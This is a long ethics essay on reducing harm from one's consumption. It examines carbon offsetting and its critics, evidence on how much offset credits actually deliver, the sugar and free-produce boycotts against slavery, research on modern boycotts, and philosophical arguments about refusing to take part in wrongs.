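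The idea of harm reduction comes from public health. In 1984 a union of drug users in Amsterdam began exchanging used needles for clean ones to stop hepatitis B from spreading, and other cities copied the scheme as HIV spread. Many services had helped people who injected drugs only if they were trying to stop, but the exchanges did not require this. Someone who kept injecting was safer with a clean needle, and so were the people he might have infected. He might also ask for treatment later.

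Much of the case for not demanding abstinence from people who inject drugs also applies to cars and phones. Such a demand puts off people who would have cut back, and cutting back helps, since a driver who halves her mileage halves her exhaust. And no one can give up everything that has an external cost. But people who inject drugs bear most of the risk themselves, which is a good reason not to make abstinence a condition of helping them. Drivers put much of the risk on strangers, who may reasonably ask them to do more than cut back.

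### Using less and choosing better

Using less is the most dependable method because it cuts every cost. A driver who skips the 22-mile trip spares other people the exhaust, the accident risk and the delay. If she makes the trip in an electric car instead, she avoids at most $1.15 of harm, by Black and colleagues' estimates, and does nothing to reduce congestion, the largest cost.

A more efficient technology can also lead people to use it more, which economists call a rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. If a driver replaces a car that does 22 miles per gallon with one that does 33, her fuel use per mile falls by a third. If cheaper driving then leads her to drive 10 percent further, her total fuel use falls by about 27 percent, so she loses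 a fifth of the saving. She also causes roughly 10 percent more congestion. If she spends the money she saves on a flight, it could easily use up the rest of the fuel saving.

Rebound seldom makes the better version pointless, but it is a reason to choose better and use less together.

### Adding carbon and taking it out again

Some people want to take the flight anyway and make up for it. They can buy a carbon offset, which means paying someone else to take as much carbon dioxide out of the air as they emitted, or to cut emissions by that amount. Sellers issue credits for one tonne each.

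John Broome made a well-known case for offsetting in a 2012 book. He argues that if a traveller adds two tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and pays for the removal of two tonnes, the air holds as much carbon dioxide as if she had stayed at home, so she does no expected harm. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson quote him as concluding that someone who offsets everything does no harm by her emissions, and therefore no injustice. Offsetting is also cheap. According to *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), which rejects the idea that offsetting is morally the same as never emitting, an average American could offset more than 14 tonnes a year for $210.

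Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, shows that the argument depends on how emissions do harm. On what he calls the big-bucket model, everyone adds carbon to a common stock, and adding too much is wrong even if one person's share harms nobody. Offsets look good on this model because someone who adds carbon and removes the same amount leaves the stock unchanged. But it is hard to explain why adding carbon is wrong if it does no harm.

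On the chaotic model, which Broome adopted later, a flight is wrong because it makes harm more likely, but it also changes which storms form and where. An offset bought elsewhere can't put the original storms back. Elson illustrates this with three imaginary people:

| The traveller's choice | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | Safe | Tornado | Safe |
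| Flies | Tornado | Safe | Tornado |
| Flies and offsets | Tornado | Safe | Safe |

The offset keeps the number of tornadoes at one, but Jessica would have been safe if the traveller had stayed at home.

John and colleagues conclude that the traveller resembles Marvin, an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries, preventing at least as many deaths. They use a dropped brick to distinguish kinds of offset. If Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot and catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays the hospital, he compensates her but has still wronged her. If he instead gives the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, Gemma gets nothing. In Broome's argument, offsetting is like catching the brick, but John and colleagues think it is like giving to the charity.

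### Shaking the bag

Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that changing who suffers is different from making anyone's prospects worse. In a lottery that will harm one person in a hundred, shaking the bag before the draw will almost certainly change who suffers, but everyone's risk is still 1 in 100.

Barry and Cullity also compare three people boating upstream of a town. Meg's motor boat leaks a toxin, and she runs an extractor that removes the same amount. Peg rows, and her oars stir up toxin already there. Meg and Peg may change who falls ill, but neither raises anyone's risk. Greg drives his motor boat on one river and runs his extractor in another, so the people on the first river have a complaint. Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, objects that offsetting helps different people from those the emissions harm, which would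 make the offsetter like Greg. Barry and Cullity answer that she is like Meg, provided she buys enough offsets at the right times, because nobody can then identify a group that her actions are more likely to harm than to help.

Elson adds that there is no undisturbed pattern of storms to restore. He changes the pattern by going to the supermarket tonight instead of tomorrow, and a factory that makes bicycles changes it too. If shifting harm were unjust in itself, most ways of cutting emissions would be unjust too. This seems to me a good answer to Jessica's complaint.

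John and colleagues doubt that leaving everyone's risk unchanged is enough. In their example, a mercenary, Carolina, fires so that bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers everyone's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still acts wrongly. But she fired in order to kill, and a traveller has no such aim. A closer comparison would be a wedding guest who fires into the air to celebrate and hands out enough helmets to make everyone as safe as before. Many people would still call him reckless, perhaps because he could easily have celebrated without the gun.

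They also argue that if an offset can excuse one wrong, and there is no sharp point at which a slightly worse wrong becomes inexcusable, then a big enough offset could excuse arson. This assumes that whether an offset can excuse a wrong depends only on how serious the wrong is. Stealing £10 from a neighbour is less serious than a lifetime of emissions, yet giving £10 to a stranger doesn't make up for the theft, because the neighbour has a claim to that money.

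Even a fair offset may be a poor use of money. Stefánsson estimates that offsetting a lifetime's emissions adds at most seven years to other people's lives in total, while giving the same sum to a malaria charity would be expected to save at least one child's life. Barry and Cullity reply that someone who can do a thing safely can't justify doing it dangerously by giving the money she saves to a good cause. They accept that this doesn't explain why she shouldn't choose a lower-emission holiday and give away what she saves.

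### Paying Ned to stay at home

Barry and Cullity defend only offsets that remove carbon. They think that paying someone else to emit less, as most credits do, usually fails. Suppose A's neighbour Ned plans a polluting boat trip. A pays Ned to cancel it, then goes boating and releases the same amount of toxin. The town is no worse off than if Ned had gone, but A has taken Ned's place as the person who poisons it.

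In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Brian Berkey agrees about that case but thinks the verdict changes if A could have removed the toxin himself for the same $100. A could then have gone boating permissibly whatever Ned intended, so he isn't exploiting Ned's bad plan to excuse his own.

Ned's case doesn't quite fit the usual offset, which helps a poor family replace a smoky stove. The family does nothing wrong by cooking dinner, so the traveller doesn't take advantage of anyone's wrongdoing. But she relies on a guess about how much fuel the family would have burned without her money, and such guesses have usually been too high.

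### What a credit delivers

*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of the research, found that the most widely used offset programmes often overstate their effect on the climate by a factor of five to ten or more. The largest synthesis it cites, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), covers almost a billion tonnes of credits, a fifth of all those issued. Fewer than 16 percent of these credits represented real reductions. The share was 11 percent for cookstoves and 25 percent for projects that protect forests.

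Most of the errors come from guessing what would have happened without a project. A project that protects a forest earns credits for the trees that loggers would have cut, so its developer gets more credits by comparing it with land that is logged more heavily. The developer also usually chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the project saves its trees, the loggers may cut others elsewhere. Studies typically estimate that this leakage cancels more than 70 percent of the benefit of reduced logging, but California's rules assume 20 percent. Some Russian factories produced more of a potent greenhouse gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

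Buyers do little to correct this. They can't test a credit the way they would test steel, and many want the cheapest ones. Between 2020 and 2023, 87 percent of the offsets used by the 20 largest corporate buyers came from types of project with a high risk of exaggeration.

A project can do good even if it issues too many credits. In April 2026 Tom Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 forest projects. According to the University of Cambridge, they found that the projects had issued almost eleven times as many credits as they should have, with nine projects responsible for much of the excess. Yet four in five projects had protected forest. Supporting many of these projects could therefore be a reasonable way to save trees, but a traveller can't rely on their credits to cancel two tonnes of emissions.

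Romm and colleagues think that carefully designed cookstove and landfill gas projects can work, but that the offset market should otherwise move to permanent carbon removal. In 2023, however, the carbon dioxide captured from the air or from burning plant matter and then buried was equal to only 0.001 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

Elson defends offsets by pointing out that cutting one's own emissions is uncertain too. The plane will almost certainly fly anyway, and someone else may burn the petrol that a driver saves. This is fair, but the uncertainties don't seem equally large. On the estimates for chicken, other buyers cancel about a quarter of what one person gives up, whereas the average carbon credit delivers less than a fifth of the cut it claims. Unless other people cancel a far larger share of the savings from flights and petrol, staying at home is the more reliable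 way to cut emissions.

### Removing carbon late

Offsets usually take effect later than the emissions they are meant to cancel, which exposes people alive in the meantime to extra risk. Barry and Cullity think this extra risk is small. They start from Broome's older estimate that one person's lifetime emissions deprive other people of six months of life, and spread that harm over the thousand years or more that the carbon affects the climate. If each offset takes effect a year late, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or about four hours of life.

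By the same calculation, a delay of 25 years would leave a fortieth of the harm. But Stanford University reports that Burke and colleagues calculate that half the expected damage happens within those 25 years. Their published figures run only to 2100, discount later losses and include the lasting effects of hot years. Nature Asia's *The costs of climate change* (2026) reports that they concluded removal works well only at the time of emission. A lag of a year may not matter much by either method. The delay matters more for a tree that absorbs carbon evenly over a century, because three quarters of the carbon stays in the air for more than 25 years.

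### A return flight from London to Montreal

In March 2024 Elson flew from London to Montreal and back to see family, friends and a solar eclipse. An online calculator estimated the emissions from his economy seat at 2.09 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At Bressler's rate, that amount has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of causing a death. The site offered him two offsets. The table compares them with three other ways of working out what he owed, converting at $1.27 to the pound, roughly the rate at the time.

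| Payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cheapest credits, typically for cookstoves, at face value | £14.61 |
| Tree planting in Britain, at face value | £59.40 |
| Enough cookstove credits to cover the flight if 11 percent are real | £133 |
| The damage at $66 a tonne (DICE, 2023 version) | £109 |
| The damage at $1,013 a tonne (Burke and colleagues) | £1,667 |

Elson paid the £14.61, saying the trip was already expensive enough. If his credits were average for cookstoves, he covered about a ninth of the flight. Buying nine times as many would cover all of it only if he spread the money over many projects, because extra credits from a project that achieved nothing would not help. The trees are also a risk, since only 18 percent of 174 tree-planting organisations in one survey mentioned any monitoring after planting.

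The 2.09 tonnes is one seat's share of the plane's emissions. Berkey thinks one passenger's effect is almost certainly much smaller, but he supports charging for the full share, since otherwise every passenger could offset and some of the plane's emissions would still not be covered. The argument about chickens also suggests that a passenger's average effect may be closer to her share than it looks.

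So about £110 to £130 is a more realistic price for the damage than £14.61, and even that is far too low if Burke and colleagues are right. A traveller can pay for the damage without claiming to have cancelled it. But nobody can deliver the money to the people the flight will harm, so even if the amount is right, it goes to other people.

### Costs that nobody can offset

Carbon dioxide is unusually easy to offset in principle, because a tonne does much the same harm wherever it is emitted and nobody knows whom it will harm. Few external costs are like that. Fumes harm people near the road, so a driver in Mexico City who pays for cleaner buses in Oslo is in Greg's position. To offset her fumes, she would have to clean the air her own neighbours breathe.

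Forced labour is even harder to offset. Suppose Aisha buys a dress from Bob's cart and pays to free a slave in another country. The freed person gains a great deal, and Aisha may have done more good than harm. But the people who sewed her dress are still enslaved, and Bob can put her money towards the next batch. John and colleagues mention a parody website, CheatNet, which invited people to offset an affair by paying someone else to be faithful. The joke works because the betrayed partner has a claim that no other couple's happiness can satisfy. Bob's slaves have a much stronger claim, and even money sent directly to them would compensate them for a wrong that was still going on.

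Money alone can't make up for a loss of power either. If the drivers in the town without buses paid the older woman's taxi fares, she could get about again, but she would depend on their goodwill, like the beggar in Allais's example. Before the cuts she could board a bus without asking anyone. The drivers can help restore that independence only by getting the bus service back.

### Does compensation make a harmful system comfortable?

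Critics of needle exchange feared that clean needles would encourage drug use. Many people similarly worry that consumers who minimise harm may ease their consciences enough to keep a bad system going. The campaign group EIA UK's briefing *2026 EIA Position on Carbon Credits and Offsetting* (2026) argues that offsetting undermines real action on climate change. Romm and colleagues call offsetting a moral hazard, because people use bad credits to justify emissions that they might otherwise have cut.

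There is little direct evidence on whether buying offsets affects how much companies cut emissions themselves. Some industry reports find that companies that buy many offsets cut their own emissions faster, but these companies may just care more about the climate. Romm and colleagues cite an analysis of 89 companies that used about a quarter of all offsets in 2022. It found no significant difference in ambition between the climate strategies of companies that offset and those that didn't. This is evidence against the industry's claim, but it doesn't show that offsets make companies do less.

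Research on needle exchange has mostly found no increase in drug use, so making an activity safer doesn't necessarily make it more common. But clean needles prevent infections, whereas most carbon credits don't cut emissions by the amount claimed. Someone who pays £14.61 to offset a flight and believes its emissions have been cancelled out has no climate reason to want cleaner planes.

Romm and colleagues discuss a way round this, in which a company pays for climate projects without counting them against its own emissions. It might tax itself an amount equal to the damage it does and spend the money on good projects. A traveller could do the same with her £109. She would still count the 2.09 tonnes as hers, and each payment would remind her that flying harms other people.

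She could also work to change the system while using it. Ensia (2019) makes this a condition of offsetting, along with continued cuts in one's own emissions, and the Pontifical Academy for Life asked much the same of parents who had no other vaccine. Campaigning is hard to measure, and people can easily claim to do it while doing very little. But it can address harms that payments can't, including the forced labour and the lost buses. It is also the best answer to the worry about comfort, since someone who spends her evenings trying to change a system is unlikely to have grown comfortable with it.

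## What has refusing to use or buy things achieved?

Shoppers who object to how a company treats people can campaign while still buying its products, or they can stop buying them and ask others to do the same. In the early 1790s, several hundred thousand people in Britain gave up sugar because enslaved people had grown it. This is the best-known large-scale refusal, though it is hard to say how much it achieved.

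### Five pounds of sugar a week

In April 1791 the House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's bill to abolish the slave trade by a large majority. Three months later William Fox, a Baptist bookseller in London, published an anonymous pamphlet urging people to give up sugar and rum from the West Indies. Julie Holcomb describes these events in *Moral Commerce* (2016), a history of boycotts of slave-grown goods. One scholar estimates that printers produced at least 250,000 copies of Fox's pamphlet in 1791 and 1792, more than of any other pamphlet that century.

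Fox told his readers that a family that used five pounds (2.3 kilograms) of sugar a week and gave it up for 21 months would "prevent the slavery or murder of one fellow-creature", which is one person for about 455 pounds of sugar. A sugar bowl illustrated by Chipstone, an American decorative arts foundation, has a more modest claim on its back, that if six families switch to sugar from India, "one Slave less is required". By Fox's figure, six families giving up five pounds a week each would spare more than three people in the first year.

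Like Hiller's estimate for a Sunday drive, Fox's figure is an average share of the harm per buyer. Fox also assumed that planters would buy fewer people in proportion to the sugar that British families refused. But other customers could buy some of what the abstainers left, as they do with chicken, and in 1792 demand was strong. Supplies were falling, prices were rising, and in January Parisians rioted over sugar. A planter who lost customers in Birmingham could probably find others on the Continent.

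Thomas Clarkson, who rode around the country collecting evidence against the slave trade, put the number of abstainers at 300,000. Holcomb thinks more than half a million is likely, but nobody kept a register. Some grocers reported that their sugar sales fell by a third to a half within a few months, while sales of Indian sugar rose more than tenfold. Half a million people were only about one in twenty of the population, so they probably can't account for a fall of that size across the country. The grocers who reported it may have had unusually many abstaining customers, and higher prices must have put off others.

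The boycott's clearest link to politics is the petitions of 1792. Clarkson had suggested in January that abstaining might lead more people to sign. That spring campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, with at least 390,000 names, while the trade's defenders sent four. The Commons then voted to end the trade, but only gradually, by 1796, and the House of Lords delayed the bill until the session ran out. After France executed its king and went to war with Britain in 1793, many leading abolitionists kept their distance from the boycott. By 1797 the main abolition society had suspended its work. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, about fifteen years after the boycott's peak.

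Holcomb thinks the boycott's importance was political. It drew in people outside the Quakers, who had started the campaign, and it gave women, who did most of the household shopping, a way to take part. She doesn't argue that it did the planters much economic damage. It covered only sugar, and Clarkson refused to extend it to cotton because he feared for the jobs of poor workers in Britain. Her political explanation is plausible, but the boycott, the pamphlets and the petitions all grew together, so nobody can say how many people signed a petition because they had given up sugar. Holcomb describes American campaigners who wrote to the elderly Clarkson in the 1840s to ask what effect the boycott had had on abolition.

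The same difficulty affects the second British boycott, in the 1820s. Campaigners went door to door and probably recruited even more households than in 1791. In 1833 Parliament, which by then had also received a great many petitions, passed the act that freed the slaves in most British colonies.

### Free produce in America

American abolitionists tried something more demanding, asking people to buy only "free produce", meaning goods made without slave labour. Glickman (2009), in *Buying Power*, a history of American consumer activism, points out that these campaigners mobilised shoppers on behalf of slaves, whereas the later "consumer movement" aimed mainly to benefit consumers themselves. The abolitionists were therefore asking people to accept worse and more expensive goods for the sake of strangers.

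Few people tried to buy only "free produce", meaning goods made without slave labor. Holcomb gives an estimate of five to six thousand at the movement's height, with about 1,500 members in its societies. A campaign newspaper claimed in 1847 that 10,000 Quakers were abstaining. Even 10,000 would have been a small minority of abolitionists, since antislavery societies had about 100,000 members a decade earlier.

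Goods made without slave labor were hard to find. In the 1790s a group in Philadelphia promoted maple sugar as a replacement for cane sugar, but maples grew only in some places, and the sugar was too moist for most sweets and tasted of maple. Holcomb quotes a granddaughter of two leading campaigners who remembered the sweets as "an abomination". Cotton grown by free workers was scarce too. In 1828 a New York merchant had to charge 19 to 21 cents a yard for his cloth, well above the price of similar slave-grown cotton.

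George Taylor, a Quaker who ran a free produce shop in Philadelphia from 1847 to 1867, spent much of his time looking for stock. The goods he found were often out of season, poor in quality and expensive, and in the 1850s he leased a small mill to make his own cloth. Scarcity put off customers, and with so few customers, producers had little reason to supply more. A Quaker association in Philadelphia raised its output from 10,000 yards of cloth to 60,000 in about two years, but this was still a tiny amount in a country whose northern mills ran on southern cotton.

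British campaigners had asked for much less. A family could give up one product it could live without and press Parliament for one law. The Americans had to avoid sugar, cotton, rice, coffee, indigo and other goods, and they had no such law in prospect. The Constitution had barred Congress for twenty years from ending the import of slaves and had given slaveholding states extra seats. Holcomb also thinks people were more easily disgusted by sugar, which they ate, than by a shirt. Fox had told his readers that each pound of sugar contained two ounces of human flesh.

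### Why Garrison gave it up

William Lloyd Garrison, the most prominent white abolitionist in America, at first supported free produce and called for more societies to promote it, but by the mid-1830s he had begun to turn against it. In 1840 two Quaker businessmen gave him woollen cloth for a "free suit" to wear at an antislavery convention in London. He thanked them warmly, though by then he thought the cause had "comparatively small importance".

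Holcomb reports two reasons. The weaker seems to be Garrison's view that slaveholders wanted absolute power more than money, so losing customers would not move them. Slaveholders certainly wanted power, but few could have kept a plantation going without selling its crop. The boycott's problem was that it never came close to stopping those sales.

Garrison also objected that free produce gave people a "pretext to do nothing more for the slave because they do so much" to find the right goods. A supporter could spend her energy on shopping, which upset nobody, and feel that she had done her part. His ally Samuel May compared relying mainly on the boycott to "bailing out the Atlantic with a spoon".

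Elihu Burritt, who campaigned for free produce in the 1850s, expected the opposite. He thought that refusing slave-made goods at every meal would keep people's antislavery feelings alive and make them more active in other ways. Sarah Pugh, an officer of the national free produce society, defended abstaining even if it helped nobody. She later told her niece, "I can never know that any slave was personally helped", but said that she had to live with her own conscience. (Whether this is a good enough reason is a question about the ethics of refusal and not about its results.)

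Robertson (2017) concludes in *Marketing Social Justice* that free produce did not affect slaveholders' profits but helped abolitionists take their message to a wider audience. Slavery in the United States ended through a civil war, and it is hard to see a direct link between that and what people bought. The disagreement between Garrison and Burritt is easier to study, because psychologists can test whether small personal sacrifices make people more or less willing to support political change.

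### What modern boycotts win

Most evidence on modern boycotts comes from Brayden King, who studies organisations at Northwestern University. He collected boycotts that at least one of five national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005, all against publicly traded American companies. Commetric's *Consumer Boycotts* (2020) puts the sample at 133. About a quarter won some concession from the company.

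The one-in-four success rate applies only to boycotts that were already in the national news. King (2011) acknowledges that his sample leaves out the many boycotts that newspapers ignored, and those presumably did worse. A concession also doesn't mean that the harm stopped, since a promise to review suppliers counts as one. Some companies would have changed their policy even without a boycott.

King (2008), in *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism*, found that companies were more likely to give way when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already suffered and their sales were falling. Kellogg School (2011) reports that a target's share price fell by nearly 1 percent for each day of national newspaper coverage. In a 2017 interview for Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said that media attention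 predicted success better than the number of participants, and that a typical boycott had little effect on sales. He said this was because people keep buying what they are used to, and boycotters often weren't customers anyway, as with animal rights activists who boycott KFC.

Cause and effect are uncertain here, because journalists may give more space to boycotts backed by strong evidence, and that evidence may be what persuades the company. But records of what people buy support the finding that sales rarely fall. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, studied store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports her conclusion that pressure from consumers rarely works, and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company.

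A boycott can increase its target's sales. In July 2020 many Latino leaders called for a boycott of Goya, an American food company, after its head praised President Trump. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* reports that media outlets ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, only 18 of which mentioned the rival campaign to buy its products. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu later examined Goya's sales records and found that sales rose by 22 percent and were back to normal within three weeks.

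Tesla is the main recent exception. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham et al., 2025) compared American counties with more and fewer Democratic voters, and estimated that Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 without Elon Musk's political activities. Many buyers chose electric and hybrid cars from other makers. Much of this was individuals going off the brand, with no organiser. It probably worked because of conditions that were almost entirely absent for free produce: the offended people were the company's natural customers, had good alternatives, and would have had to drive the car in front of their neighbours.

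If King is right, someone who joins a boycott by quietly buying another brand adds very little to the pressure on the company. She adds more by standing outside the shop with a sign or giving a reporter her name, which she can do even if she was never a customer. The inefficacy problem therefore looks different for an organised boycott. Her missing purchase doesn't have to change an order, because the company is responding to bad publicity, though she is still only one protester among many.

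King's data stop in 2005, before social media made it easy to call for a boycott, and cover only American companies. In 2017 King wondered whether boycotts were becoming less effective, because there were now so many that a company could wait for people to lose interest.

### Whether refusal spreads

Refusing can also change what other people do. In 2017 Steve Westlake, then a researcher at Cardiff University, surveyed people who knew someone who had given up flying because of climate change. About half said they flew less because of that person's example. The survey relied on people's own accounts of why they changed, and those who admire a friend for not flying may already have wanted to fly less. Respondents also didn't say how many flights they had cut.

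Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton (2017) tested the idea on actual choices by giving people queuing at a university café one of two messages about meat. Of those who read that 30 percent of Americans had recently started trying to eat less meat, 34 percent ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17 percent of those who read only that 30 percent of Americans tried to eat less of it. So a small minority may be persuasive if people believe it is growing. But when Alaa Aldoh and colleagues (2021) tried similar messages online with British participants, they found no effect on their interest in eating less meat or their intention to do so.

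The café result is more relevant to campaigns than to a person who abstains alone. One friend giving up flying isn't evidence that a growing number of people are doing so, and nobody sees a customer privately stop buying a brand. Westlake's results suggest that one person's example can influence friends, but there is no good estimate of how many of other people's flights or meals it prevents.

### Garrison's worry, tested

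After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the shutdown that followed, the Japanese public made great efforts to save electricity. In survey experiments there with more than 14,000 people, Seth Werfel (2017) asked a random selection to report which energy-saving actions they had taken. Those people were less likely than the rest to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger for people who had done more. They seemed to think individuals' efforts had made government action less necessary.

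This is close to what Garrison feared. But Werfel varied only whether people were reminded of their efforts, not whether they had saved energy, so the experiment can't show that people who save energy become less political over the years. A single questionnaire also can't test Burritt's claim, which was about a daily habit.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, ran six experiments on a related question. Some participants could support only a carbon tax, while others could also support a "nudge" that would enrol households in renewable electricity plans unless they opted out. People supported the tax less when the nudge was available, apparently because it offered hope of a painless solution. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve.

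This is only indirect evidence about abstention, because a nudge is a government policy and not a personal sacrifice. It does suggest that campaigners should be honest about how much a refusal achieves. By this reasoning, Fox took a risk when he told each family that it could save a life by changing what it put in its tea, since a family that believed him might have felt it had done enough.

Yet the abstainers of 1791 and 1792 don't seem to have lost interest in politics, since the boycott was at its height when the petitions poured in. One likely reason is that many had agreed to give up sugar until Parliament acted, so going without it reminded them that the law had not yet changed. Werfel's participants had saved electricity to get through a shortage, and nobody had asked them to link it to a tax. If this explanation is right, whether abstaining weakens support for a law depends largely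 on what people think they are abstaining for. This is a guess from one historical case, though, and would be worth testing in an experiment.

### Practising what one preaches

Opponents of the sugar boycott liked to accuse boycotters of inconsistency. One asked how people who called sugar "Negro flesh" could eat with silver forks, since slaves had mined the silver. Climate campaigners who fly to conferences now face the same criticism, and there is good evidence that it harms them.

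Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) described to participants a climate researcher who advised people to save energy, and varied whether the researcher had a large or a small carbon footprint. Participants found the researcher with the large footprint much less credible and were less willing to follow the advice. In a 2019 paper, the same team found that a communicator's footprint also affected support for the public policies the communicator recommended. The damage was much smaller if the communicator had cut a once-large footprint.

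Westlake, Christina Demski and Nick Pidgeon (2024) got similar results in a British survey experiment about politicians and celebrities. People were more willing to cut back on flying or make other large changes when leaders did so themselves, and they thought better of those leaders. But in all these experiments, people read a short description and then said what they would do. The description drew their attention to the person's footprint, whereas most people who hear a speaker on the radio know nothing about how she travels.

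Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied real decisions in a Connecticut campaign in which local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the scheme recruited about 63 percent more households than those who had not. The volunteers weren't assigned at random, and keen volunteers may have been both more likely to install panels and better at recruiting, but survey experiments supported the idea that neighbours took the panels as a sign that the volunteer was sincere. The study concerns adopting a technology, not giving one up, and the volunteers with panels were asking people to do exactly what they had done.

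Living by the message probably makes a campaigner's advocacy more effective. It gives her less reason to go to extremes, since people respond well to someone who has visibly cut back. Abstaining doesn't have this benefit for people who never speak about the subject.

### From Benjamin Lay to William Fox

The sugar boycott began with people who refused almost alone. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, avoided everything that slaves had made. He wore coarse clothes, sometimes lived in a cave, and splattered slave-owning Quakers with fake blood. The Quakers expelled him in 1738. John Woolman, a gentler man, also refused slave-made goods. He persuaded a small group of American Quakers to join him and took the idea to Britain, where it attracted little interest at first. He died in 1772, almost twenty years before Fox's pamphlet.

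Organisation in the intervening years made the difference. From 1783 a small group of well-connected British Quakers placed articles against slavery in newspapers, often anonymously, and distributed tens of thousands of tracts and pamphlets. A national society followed in 1787, with Anglican allies, local correspondents and a supporter in Parliament. When the Commons rejected Wilberforce's bill in 1791, Fox's pamphlet offered a frustrated public something to do, and the network helped distribute it.

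So private refusal can matter a great deal if an organisation later takes it up, but it is much harder to say how often that happens. Historians know about Lay and Woolman because a movement followed them, while people whose refusal led nowhere mostly left no record. Modern researchers also lack this evidence. They can find boycotts in newspapers and show volunteers descriptions of low-carbon celebrities, but no study has followed a large number of ordinary abstainers for years to see whether anyone joined them.

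## When is refusing altogether better than careful use?

Sarah Pugh kept refusing slave-made goods although she could never know that this had helped a single slave. If she was right to do so, a person can have a good reason to give something up whether or not boycotts work. Otherwise, refusing without effect only makes life harder for the person who refuses, and perhaps for people who rely on her.

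### Not lending oneself to a wrong

The American writer Henry David Thoreau paid no poll tax for six years, because he would not support a government that allowed slavery and had invaded Mexico. He spent one night in jail, and then somebody paid the tax for him. In *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849) he argues that nobody has to devote his life to ending a wrong, even an enormous one, because he may properly have other things to do. But he must at least "wash his hands of it" and stop giving it practical support. Thoreau adds that anyone who pursues other things must first check that he isn't sitting on another man's shoulders.

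Thoreau did not think every injustice called for refusal. He thought people could let some injustices go as the "necessary friction" of government, and he would not have made a fuss about a tax on imports. He thought people should refuse when the state "requires you to be the agent of injustice to another". By that test, a driver who lengthens a traffic jam is adding friction, while someone who buys a dress from Bob, knowing that his slaves made it, is much closer to being an agent of injustice.

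Thoreau's argument fits shopping less well than it fits tax. He was refusing allegiance to the state, and a customer owes a shop no allegiance. He said he didn't care to trace his dollar until it bought a man or a musket, because "the dollar is innocent". But his image of sitting on another man's shoulders does apply to shopping, since buyers live partly on other people's forced work. Thoreau also predicted that slavery in America would end if one honest man gave up his slaves and went to jail for withdrawing his support from the state. He was far too hopeful, but the duty not to lend himself to the wrong doesn't depend on the prediction.

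Sometimes a person has no support to withdraw and can only object. The American philosopher Thomas Hill begins *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1991) with someone who knows that her protest will change nothing and may cost her something. Some people admire her for speaking out, while others call her foolish and suspect she only wants to be, or appear, morally pure. Hill thinks such a protest can still achieve something by separating her from a group that is doing wrong. Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, reports his conditions that she must really condemn what the group does and show it in an outward act. A symbolic protest also counts only if she has no chance of opposing the wrong effectively.

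These conditions are hard for the typical abstainer to meet. A woman who switches to another brand of phone without telling anyone has done nothing that others could recognise as a protest. And if she could have joined a campaign against the mine, she can't justify making a symbolic gesture instead.

Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote about complicity in climate change) gives a more personal reason for refusing. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he describes the chemist George, who is in poor health and can't find work. George's wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously.

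Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, should tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is wrong. He argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that some people have built their lives around a commitment such as opposing these weapons. If George must drop his commitment whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would produce more happiness, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

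Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visiting botanist shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that the botanist should shoot.

Integrity gives a few people a good reason to abstain, such as someone who has campaigned against factory farming for thirty years and won't eat chicken at a wedding. It gives little reason to a driver who has never made a commitment of not driving. It can explain why George may refuse, but his zealous rival doesn't share his reason, so it doesn't show that everyone must.

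### Clean hands and baked beans

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" is about the excuse in its title. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells his best-known example. Bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they come back with qualms, but notice that each lunch consists of a hundred beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and they leave with all the beans, pleased, believing they have done no harm.

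The villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count, each as a fraction of the harm they do together. He called this the principle of divisibility. It removes one excuse for careless use, that one person's share is too small to matter. But it gives George no reason to refuse, because his refusal would not reduce the harm at all. Glover said that people who refuse in such cases while others suffer for it have a "possessive attitude" to their own virtue.

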